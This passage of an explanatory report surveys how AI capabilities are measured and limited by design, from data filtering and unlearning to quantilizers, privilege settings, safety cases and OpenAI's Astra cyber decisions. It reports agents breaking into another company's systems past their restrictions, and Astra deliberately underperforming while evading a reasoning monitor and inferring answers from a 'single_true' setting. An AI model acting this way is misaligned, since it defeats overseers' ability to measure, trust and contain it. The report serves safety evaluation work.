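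Another reply is that AI may do worse on real work than on benchmarks but improve just as quickly. Todd notes in *The most important graph in AI* that METR rated how messy its tasks were and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate. If this holds for work inside AI companies, a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings to close, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. It would take about eight years if the 80% horizon doubles only every 19 months. However, none of METR's original tasks was as messy as new research, so the similar rate may not hold there.

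METR's November results support each side on a different point. Models kept improving quickly on checkable tasks but did poorly at work that needs judgement. OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern, as agents succeeded at 79% of work monitoring training runs but only 29% of work creating environments for training and testing models. OpenAI's researchers also said that people were still responsible for most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

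Agents with short horizons can still have a large effect on research when people supervise them. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked about giving up staff instead, the median was 40%. These answers may be as unreliable as other self-reports, but they suggest that an agent can be valuable even if it often fails.

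The argument about horizons is separate from the argument about whether AI is speeding up its own development, because agents could speed up progress on easily checked tasks without being able to finish a long research project alone. thezvi read METR's investigation of Anthropic as a sign that AI systems might be less than a year from improving themselves without much human help. Naam cites economists who attribute much of Anthropic's faster progress to greater spending and other inputs, while METR, according to Infobae, was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

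### Predicting success from what a task demands

Evaluators would not need a new trial for every task if they could predict success from the task's features. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more for the hardest tasks.

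The method has three steps:

1. A language model rates the demands of many test questions using written guidelines with examples for each level.
2. The researchers test an AI model on these questions. For each scale, they select questions on which no other demand is higher, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability on the scale, and the 18 abilities form its profile.
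3. They train a small program to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly from the question's demands and how easy it is to guess. The program can then make predictions for new questions.

For example, suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 in logical reasoning, 4.5 in computing knowledge and 2 in understanding other people's minds. Finding a flaw in a short program might demand levels of 3, 3 and 0 in those abilities, so the model will probably succeed. Talking an employee into revealing a password might demand 2, 1 and 4, so the model will probably fail.

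Unlike an average score, an ability measured this way should stay the same when the mix of questions changes. Zhou and colleagues estimated Llama 3.1 405B's ability in the natural sciences at 4.3, using questions on which it scored 62% overall. If they had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's score would have fallen below 40%, but its estimated ability would still have been 4.3.

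They tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They measured the predictor's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model answers correctly than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Predictor using task demands | Language model trained to predict success |
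|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the predictor's training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | Much lower than on familiar tasks |

The predicted probabilities also differed from the actual success rates by only about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and 4 points for new benchmarks. The advantage of using demands was greatest on unfamiliar material, where an overseer would need it most. But accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, and developers now rely heavily on these models.

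The results cover only written questions and include few tasks for agents. The best models still often succeeded at the highest level of difficulty, so the tests could not show clearly where those models start to fail. A workplace differs more from a benchmark than two benchmarks differ from each other, so the accuracy of predictions about real work would probably be below 0.75. None of the scales covers manual skill, the consequences of a mistake or the resistance of an opponent. Researchers can add scales, but they would need records of real successes and failures to check whether the new scales improve the predictions.

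Task length is only one of the 18 demands, which helps explain why models with long time horizons can fail at short tasks. An evaluator could rate the steps of an attack or a research project on these demands to find which demands exceed the model's abilities. This would help the evaluator choose which steps to test in an expensive trial.

### Errors in both directions

Tests overstate practical power when they leave out obstacles, and understate it when they leave out advantages that a real user would have.

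| What the test leaves out | Likely error | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Score too optimistic | A laboratory trial with novices |
| Choosing a goal and recognising a dead end | Score too optimistic | An open research question that experts grade |
| Opponents and colleagues | Score too optimistic | An exercise with real people |
| Better tools and longer runs | Score too pessimistic | Thorough elicitation with a large budget |
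| Skilled users | Score too pessimistic | A trial arm with trained specialists |

Both errors can be large, and evaluators can't assume that they cancel out. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt success on one security test 14-fold, while Naam's comparison suggests that benchmark horizons are more than 30 times too long for research at OpenAI. These corrections concern different abilities and users, so combining them into a single factor would be meaningless.

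The size of each error depends on who uses the model. A novice trying to make a virus faces most of the obstacles that a written test omits, and the Hong trial suggests that high scores on biology tests greatly overstated how much models helped novices in 2025. A skilled attacker looking for flaws in published software faces few of those obstacles and can make thousands of attempts, so a standard security test is more likely to understate the danger. Evaluators should therefore estimate what a model can do in practice separately for each kind of user.

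## Limiting particular powers by design

A developer can try to limit what a system can do by building the limit into the system. The developer might keep facts about pathogens out of a model, switch off part of the model for most users, or give an agent no network connection. If the limit works, the developer can argue that the system is safe without relying only on tests in which it failed to show a dangerous ability. People proposed versions of this idea long before anyone could try them on a capable language model.

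### Early proposals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "stunting" for limiting a system's intellectual abilities or its access to information, for instance by running it on slow hardware. He saw a dilemma in how much to stunt a system, because a heavily stunted one is just weak software, while a lightly stunted one may be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent. A very intelligent system might also work out a great deal from little information.

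Yudkowsky proposed limiting the tasks an AI system is given as well as the system itself. His Task AGI is an artificial general intelligence (a system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's) that carries out a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort. It can ask its users questions before and during a task. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that such a system may need only limited powers, so its designers can leave some abilities out. For example, a system that designs bridges doesn't need a detailed model of how its operators think, which it could use to manipulate them. The designers would try never to run a dangerous search, rather than run it and then make sure it returns a safe answer.

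In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needs a single general agent. He described a collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translation or developing new services. Together, these services could eventually do everything a general agent could. Drexler argued that restricting the resources and information each service receives limits what it can do. He claimed only that this eases the problem of controlling general agents, and warned that the services could still empower bad actors.

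A narrow task doesn't by itself limit the means a system uses to carry it out. OpenAI's agents had narrowly defined tasks in July 2026 and still broke into another company's systems. A Task AGI would therefore need limits on its effort and methods as well as on its tasks.

### Why a general system is hard to limit

Arbital gives two obstacles. The first is that becoming more capable helps with almost any goal. A system that schedules deliveries would do its job better with more computing power, more traffic data and better planning methods. Its designers would have to block the tendency to seek such improvements wherever it could arise.

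The second obstacle is that a system can often rebuild a specific ability from general ones. A general intelligence doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't set the two abilities at different levels. They have to understand how the system works internally before they can tell which abilities can be limited without affecting others.

Some alignment researchers argue that dangerous and useful abilities are inseparable. On their view, general intelligence is a single property, and any system that can do original science can also plan a takeover. Others reply that AI systems have repeatedly mastered tasks that once seemed to require general intelligence, such as chess and translation, without acquiring every other ability. Whether the abilities can be separated depends partly on which one a developer wants to remove. A model could lack the facts needed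 to grow a particular virus and still reason well about biology. It is harder to imagine a model that can find software faults for defenders but not for attackers, because both need the same skill.

### Quantilizers

A designer can also leave a system's abilities alone and limit how hard it searches for the best action. Arbital calls this mild optimization and treats it as a very general kind of limitation. The best-known mathematical version is the quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor described in 2016. It needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans that a careful employee might propose, and works as follows:

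1. Score every action in the trusted distribution by how well it seems to achieve the goal.
2. Keep the best-scoring fraction *q* of the distribution, measured by probability.
3. Choose at random from that fraction, in proportion to the original probabilities.

Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding all but a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*)/*q* for every action. If *c*(*a*) is the cost of an action and is never negative, then

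Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The expected cost of the quantilizer's choice is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. If *q* is 0.1 and the trusted distribution's expected cost is 0.001, the quantilizer's is at most 0.01.

For example, suppose an employee is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, one of which would be a disaster causing 1 unit of harm. In the worst case, the scoring is so wrong that it ranks the disastrous plan first.

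| *q* | Plans that remain | Average rank of the chosen plan | Chance of disaster in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50th percentile | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95th percentile | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.5th percentile | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | The top plan | 100% |

The last row is an ordinary maximizer, which always takes the plan with the best score. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gets most of the benefit of choosing carefully and has at most ten times the original risk. The designer doesn't have to know which plan is disastrous or how the scoring might go wrong. Unlike most limits on AI systems, this guarantee doesn't weaken as the system gets better at finding high-scoring plans.

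The strength of the guarantee depends on how rare harmful plans are in the trusted distribution. If 5% of the proposed plans would cause a disaster, the bound at *q* = 0.1 is 50%. If 20% would, the bound is 200%, which rules out nothing. A designer who used a language model to generate the plans would first have to show that harmful ones were rare. By the rule from testing for rare behaviour, the designer would need about 3,000 independent samples without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001.

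Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. A quantilizer that makes 100 separate decisions, each with an expected harm of up to 0.01 disasters, could cause one disaster on average. The problem is worse when the system separately quantilizes each step of a harmful plan. The probability of the whole sequence can then rise by a factor of 10 at every step, so after three steps a base expected harm of 0.001 gives a bound of 1. The designer can avoid this by having the system quantilize over complete plans, but a trusted distribution of long plans is harder to collect.

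A quantilizer also can't choose anything that the trusted distribution lacks. If only one plan in a million would solve the problem, *q* has to be about one in a million for the system to choose it reliably, and the bound is then a million times the original cost. The method suits work that people already do fairly well and want done somewhat better.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from knowing something is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text that might help someone create a biological threat. They used a language model to collect key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their stronger filter removed every flagged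 document, which was 8.4% of all documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, a weaker filter passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which returned nearly half of them to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had lost with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing among four options should score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the harder version. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did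 worse than the unfiltered model but retained some ability.

Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability, as the filtered models matched the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. These tests might miss some damage, because the filter removed about one document in twelve and many of those would have been harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training on the biology papers. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

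But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two chips. The researchers accept that anyone who could run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since creating the WMDP tests and the accompanying papers cost more than $200,000. Filtering therefore helps limit what people with little money or expertise can do with a model, but it does much less to limit a state that has its own biologists and documents.

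### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but easy with the abstract of the relevant paper. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the models' general ability to read and reason about biology, as the second of Arbital's obstacles would suggest.

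This result also matters for agents that can search the web, since a search can return what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model may add little. This seems right for a fact that is easy to find and understand, but less convincing for a plan that requires combining dozens of papers, because a model that reads biology well could do that much faster than a novice.

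A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this arrangement, which resembles Drexler's proposal to control the information each service receives. The company would have to protect the database as carefully as the model.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavioural tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic or generally harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because explaining a laboratory method requires precise facts found in only a few documents, while being rude or complying with a harmful request does not. If they are right, filtering can't replace training a model to behave well.

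### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose some of its knowledge. It appeals to developers because they don't have to repeat pretraining. One family of methods, circuit breaking, adds small adjustments that scramble a model's internal processing of text on a forbidden topic while leaving other processing alone.

Unlearning can match filtering until the model is modified. Models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method, answered slightly fewer multiple-choice biology questions correctly than filtered models did. Adding a paper's abstract to the prompt helped the filtered models answer, but not the circuit-broken ones. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking, even though the training wasn't meant to restore the knowledge.

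*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another unlearning method, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the forbidden topic. After this training, a model with 800 million weights predicted that text badly, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the damage. O'Brien's filtered models withstood roughly 600 times as much text, although the models and measures differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Both experiments suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge that the weights still contain.

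*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to make the loss of a forbidden skill last by interfering with how models learn. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would reduce the error. In many language models, part of each gradient passes through a gate with input *u*, and the gate's slope multiplies that part. The slope is 0.5 when *u* is 0 but only about −0.0004 when *u* is −10. The method finds the gates that matter most for learning the forbidden skill and pushes their inputs far below zero, so later training changes the weights behind them very little. The argument covers only the gates the developer selected, so the protection depends on whether a model could learn the skill through other gates.

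Unlearning can still be useful as a second layer of protection. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to several kinds of attack and protected it against information in the prompt, which filtering alone did not do. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both retraining and a prompt containing the answer.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

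Filtering depends on labelling billions of documents correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, O'Brien's biology classifier had to flag more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Even then, 20,000 of every million hazardous documents would get through. Shilov and most of his co-authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Their paper studies a method that tolerates such mistakes.

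Their method reserves a small part of the model for the forbidden topic and deletes that part after training. It treats documents in three ways:

- Documents that clearly concern the forbidden topic change only the reserved weights.
- For documents that are clearly about something else, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Documents with no clear label can change any weight.

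Some hazardous documents will be unlabelled, but the model tends to store what it learns from them in the reserved weights anyway, because those weights already specialise in the topic. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this in small models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Less knowledge of Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

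They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Learning everything else took 6% more computation. The table shows how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of a normally trained one. RMU is an unlearning method. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Retraining needed to restore biology |
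|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filtering | 92 million tokens |
| Removable weights | 92 million tokens |

Removable weights lasted as long as strict filtering and kept more of the related knowledge. Both limits still failed completely once the model was trained on an amount of text that a determined person could assemble. The model was also very small by current standards, and Wikipedia's biology articles are a much broader target than the few facts that matter for a weapon.

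Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several topics at once. They added a small module to every layer for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each topic's modules on or off after training, so one model can serve 16 combinations. The method closely matched filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. It produced the five versions in their main comparison from one training run, while filtering needed five.

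They used a compute ratio to measure how much of an ability remained. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the topic as well as a normal model 60% of the way through its training. When labels were missing from half of the training data, the ratio on forbidden topics was 0.60 with removable modules and 0.85 with filtering. Removable modules were clearly better, but 0.60 is still far from zero. Much of what remains is ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which any good model will have. The topic-specific share seems to grow with model size, because larger models showed a wider gap between forbidden and permitted topics.

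The evidence has two weaknesses as support for a firm limit on what a model can do. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not whether a model without the cybersecurity module is worse at breaking into a server. They also don't know whether later training, which now produces many of a model's abilities, would preserve the separation. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks might teach the whole model to attack computer systems, even if every paper on the subject had been used to train only the module.

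Developers with a finished model may not want to train another, so *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the existing model. The method applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. It freezes the shared parts of the model and sets aside some experts for hazardous text. Only those experts learn from such text, and the router can't select them for ordinary text. The original experts then train on ordinary text alone, so the hazardous knowledge they held should fade. The critical question is whether it fades enough, because much knowledge has survived other attempts to remove it after training.

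### Giving each request only the ability it needs

The methods so far either give everyone the same reduced model or require the developer to plan the divisions before training. In computer security, the principle of least privilege holds that each user or program should have only the access it needs. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle inside a language model. It defines privilege as the set of internal computations the model can reach while answering a request.

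Their system has three parts. A monitor collects information about the request, an allocator chooses a level of privilege, and an enforcer applies that level inside the model. To build the enforcer, they rewrite a grid of weights *W* as a sum of simpler pieces in a fixed order:

*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_*g* *a*_*g*

Here each *b* is a column of numbers, each *a* is a row, and *g* is the privilege level. Lowering *g* drops terms from the end of the sum, so every computation available at a low level is also available at a higher one. The researchers train the model at full privilege and at randomly chosen lower levels, because otherwise it would produce nonsense when terms were missing.

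On simple problems such as checking whether brackets match, lowering privilege made the model fail on hard cases first and did not affect easy ones. In a model with half a billion weights, Rauba and colleagues found settings that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, without lowering the other scores they measured. At low privilege levels, simple statistical tools could no longer recover the answers from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model had not merely stopped outputting them.

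Some of their allocators raise privilege when the model seems uncertain. That saves computation on easy requests, but it would be a poor rule for dangerous topics, where a hard question may be one the model should not answer. For safety, the maximum privilege should depend on who is asking and what they are authorised to do. Rauba and colleagues also warn that prompting or fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities.

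### Why security composes and utility does not

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, give each user a separate profile of settings within one set of weights. Their main model had 1.7 billion weights and 84 controls with ten levels each. If one rule bars a user from biology and another bars them from chemistry, the system sets each control to the lower of the two levels the rules require.

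The researchers conclude that security composes, meaning that combining limits in this way weakens none of them. This holds if lowering a control never improves the model's answers on a forbidden topic. The combined profile is at least as low as the biology profile on every control, so the model can do no better at biology under both limits than under the biology limit alone. The same holds for chemistry.

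The assumption is not strictly true. In tests of single controls, 383 of 2,016 changes raised a score, by up to 4.3 percentage points. The conclusion still held approximately on questions that had not been used to choose the profiles. Adding further limits weakened an existing one in only 35 of 180 comparisons, never by a statistically significant amount. On average, the added limits lowered the forbidden score by a further 1.8 to 2.8 points.

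Combining limits can damage useful abilities that each limit alone leaves intact. Suppose a model scores the right answer to a harmless question 1.0 higher than the best wrong answer. A biology limit that lowers that margin by 0.6 leaves the answer right, and so does a chemistry limit that lowers it by 0.6. Both together bring the margin to −0.2, and the model gets the question wrong. Testing each limit separately therefore can't show what they will do together. In principle, two limits that each look harmless could make a model fail every question. In one experiment, a model with both limits failed 3 of the 92 questions that it had answered correctly under each limit alone, and its general fluency also suffered.

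A developer can therefore be fairly confident that adding a restriction won't undo an earlier one, but still has to test every combination that users will receive. Three restrictions allow four combinations of two or more, and ten allow 1,013.

Vanagas and colleagues had chosen profiles that seemed to suppress each topic well, but on the held-out questions the effect shrank by half or more, and for cybersecurity it disappeared. They had allowed each profile to make the model at most 10% worse at predicting ordinary text, and no cybersecurity profile worked within that limit.

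This is some of the best evidence on whether dangerous and useful abilities can be separated. Biology and chemistry could be separated from other subjects to some degree in every set of experiments. Cybersecurity could be separated when researchers measured how well a model predicts specialist papers, but not when they asked it questions and tried to suppress the answers. One small model and one method can't settle the matter, but the pattern fits the idea that developers can remove facts more easily than skills. The abilities that caused the July break-in were mostly skills.

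### Limits on tools, networks, time and computing power

Restrictions on the system around a model limit its practical power but leave its knowledge and skills intact. For example, an agent that reviews code has to read the code, but it doesn't need permission to change the version customers use. An inspector can read a list of the agent's permissions, which isn't possible for gaps in a model's knowledge. The inspector also has to trust the software that enforces the list, and in July 2026 flaws in such software let OpenAI's agents get past their restrictions.

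A cap on computation can limit some abilities much more than others. Extra tokens barely improve medical advice, while every model needed at least 30 million to complete AISI's simulated network attack. A cap of one million tokens per task would therefore have kept any model from completing that attack, with almost no effect on someone asking about a rash. It would also stop much legitimate work on large software projects, so a developer would need higher caps for those customers. The right cap changes with each model, because a more efficient one may complete the same attack with far fewer tokens.

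If an agent rarely succeeds at a task, limiting its attempts can keep the chance of any success low. But the developer has to count attempts across all copies of the agent, since a hundred copies with ten attempts each make a thousand attempts in total.

Time limits have a similar gap. An agent that stops after an hour can't carry out a three-day attack alone, but it might leave notes that let the next agent continue. A time limit restricts long projects only if the developer also controls what passes from one run to the next. This control is difficult to maintain in ordinary work, because a company may want its agents to remember what they did yesterday.

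### Comparing the limits

The limits differ in what they bound and whom they stop. The table assumes that the developer has tested each limit and that it works as intended.

| Limit | What it bounds | Against whom it holds | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded tasks or separate services | The orders and information that each system receives | A system that might overreach while doing an honest job | The system uses resources or methods that the task did not call for |
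| Quantilizer | The expected cost of the system's choices | A system with a badly flawed measure of success | Harm occurs more than 1/*q* times as often as in the trusted distribution, or that distribution proves harmful |
| Filtered training data | The facts stored in the weights | Ordinary users without the missing documents, and people who hold the weights but lack good data | The model answers questions about facts it should never have seen, or relearns them quickly |
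| Unlearning | The knowledge that the model readily reveals | Users who can only send requests | Scores jump after brief retraining, even on unrelated text |
| Removable weights | The facts left after deletion | The same people as filtering, if the developer deletes the weights before release | The model still predicts text on the topic well after deletion |
| Privilege settings | The computations that one user's requests can reach | Users who can only send requests | The limit works on the questions used to design it but not on new ones |
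| Limits on tools, network, time and computation | Effects on the world | Users, and the system itself while it can't defeat the enforcement | Logs record connections, actions or spending outside the limits |

Which limits to use depends first on who will hold the weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can change the privilege settings and ignore the caps, so the only limits that still work are those that keep a capability out of the weights. Of these, filtering the training data has the best evidence. A company that runs the model on its own computers can use every limit in the table and replace any that fail.

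Some failures are also easier to notice than others. A connection outside the permitted network can be detected within minutes if someone is monitoring for it. A model that has kept its knowledge of pathogens will behave normally until someone asks the right question, perhaps years later and on a private machine. Developers who rely on missing knowledge therefore have to look for the failure themselves by trying to retrain the model before they release it.

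## Deciding with an uncertain estimate

Suppose a developer has decided that its models need stronger safeguards once they reach a time horizon of 16 hours, and its newest model has a measured horizon of 5 hours. The margin between the measurement and the threshold is log₂(16/5), or about 1.7 doublings. Closing it would take about 6.7 months if horizons double every four months, and about 4.9 months if they double every 89 days.

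### How much of the margin is usable

The developer may have much less time than this, because its testers may not have found the most the model can do, and users may build better tools for it after release. Suppose better elicitation would lengthen the horizon by half, later tools would add another third, and the developer needs three months to build the safeguards.

| | Horizon | Time left if horizons double every 4 months | Time left if they double every 89 days |
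|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 5 hours | 6.7 months | 4.9 months |
| With better elicitation | 7.5 hours | 4.4 months | 3.2 months |
| With later tools as well | 10 hours | 2.7 months | 2.0 months |
| After three months of building safeguards | | 0.3 months late | 1.0 month late |

The developer should therefore have started already. These subtractions are right only if the trend comes from tests with simple tools. If the trend already includes improvements in tools, subtracting them counts them twice.

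A developer can also work backwards to find the measured horizon at which it should start work:

*W* = *T*/(*e*·*g*) × 2^(−(*s* + *i*)/*d*)

Here *T* is the threshold, *e* is the gain from better elicitation, *g* is the gain from later tools, *s* is the time needed to build the safeguards, *i* is the interval between tests and *d* is the doubling time. If the developer in the example has a threshold of 16 hours and tests every three months, it should start building the safeguards when the measured horizon reaches a warning level of 2.8 hours with the slower doubling time, or 1.9 hours with the faster one.

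Errors in the measurement itself make the choice harder. For example, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer that always used the top of such an interval would treat many recent models as past the threshold, while one that used the middle would often start too late.

How cautious a developer should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If preparing costs *C*, and being unprepared when a model crosses the threshold would cost *L*, preparing is worthwhile when the probability that the model will cross is above *C*/*L*. With a cost of $20 million and a loss of $1 billion, the developer should prepare if that probability is above 2%. If preparing would prevent only half of the loss, the figure rises to 4%. When the potential harm is severe, a developer should therefore often prepare even if it thinks the model is unlikely to cross the threshold.

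### Arguing that a system can't do the harmful thing

A developer that wants to go ahead without stronger safeguards needs a reason to believe that the model is still below the threshold. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call this an inability argument. It is one of four types of argument they describe for a safety case, which is a structured justification that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It breaks the main claim down into threat models, and then into proxy tasks that testers can set.

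In the example of a small criminal group that wants to shut down a hospital, the argument might run as follows.

| Part of the argument | What the developer has to show | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model doesn't make such an attack significantly more likely | Failure of any part below |
| Threat models | The list covers every important way the model could help | A route nobody listed, such as tricking an employee |
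| Proxy tasks | A model that could help with the attack would pass the tests | A model that fails the tests but succeeds by another method |
| Elicitation | The testers got about as much from the model as an attacker would | A better scaffold, a larger budget, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Margin | The score is low enough to allow for errors and later gains | A sudden improvement, or a threshold in the wrong place |

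The main claim needs all four supporting parts. If each has a 95% chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is only about 81%. If any part fails, the developer is left without an argument that the model is safe, though the failure doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

OpenAI still relies on this kind of argument in biology. Its Critical level for biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI concludes that the model does not reach this level because it scored below the chosen threshold on four tests of biological prediction.

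| What the model has to predict | Astra's best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus shell assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well coronaviruses from bats enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria | 12.58 | 9.40 (lower is better) |

On three of the tests, OpenAI also used a version of Astra that it had trained not to refuse, which addresses the concern that refusals might have lowered the scores. The thresholds are less well supported, since OpenAI calls them preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. All four tests concern biological design, but OpenAI lists creative ideation as another obstacle that a model might remove. OpenAI also says the test results show only the least the model can do, so a score of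 0.528 leaves a narrow margin below the threshold of 0.600.

One test that OpenAI retired shows how a proxy can go wrong. Astra scored 0% at identifying which of five proteins would bind to a target, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. The testers had not told the models how many of the five would bind, but some unfinished versions of the model inferred the number from a setting whose name included "single_true".

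### Why inability arguments run out

Inability arguments were enough for most models until recently. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that it expected this to end soon. As models improve, the gap between what they can do and what would be harmful shrinks, and testers have to replace easy proxies with harder ones. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the hacking tests it used for its High level because models scored too close to the maximum. Once a model can do the harmful thing, developers can no longer argue inability for that model, and probably not for any stronger one.

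A more capable model may also be better at hiding what it can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, an automatic monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

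Astra underperformed in these experiments because OpenAI told it to, so the results are evidence about whether it can underperform on purpose, not whether it tends to. But an inability argument holds only if the model's failures are genuine. For a model like Astra, the developer therefore has to argue that the model wouldn't hide its abilities, which is a claim about its motives.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

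In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave up the inability argument in stages. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but named no tests and published no scores, so outsiders couldn't check the decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release.

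| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Evidence it published about Astra's cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Astra might be Critical; work on it that does not meet stricter controls must pause | A general reference to tests and experts |
| August 18 | The largest planned training run stays on hold | None |
| August 28 | That run restarts under new requirements | None |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | One full benchmark score and short accounts of several attacks |
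| September 3 | Astra's release begins | A system card with detailed results and outside testing |

The September evidence is much more informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra may have seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

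OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

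The security company Irregular reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 tasks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some solutions used unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks. There is strong public evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance, but weaker evidence that it can do so against many well-hardened systems, a capability that is part of OpenAI's definition of Critical.

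### What the phrase does to the burden of proof

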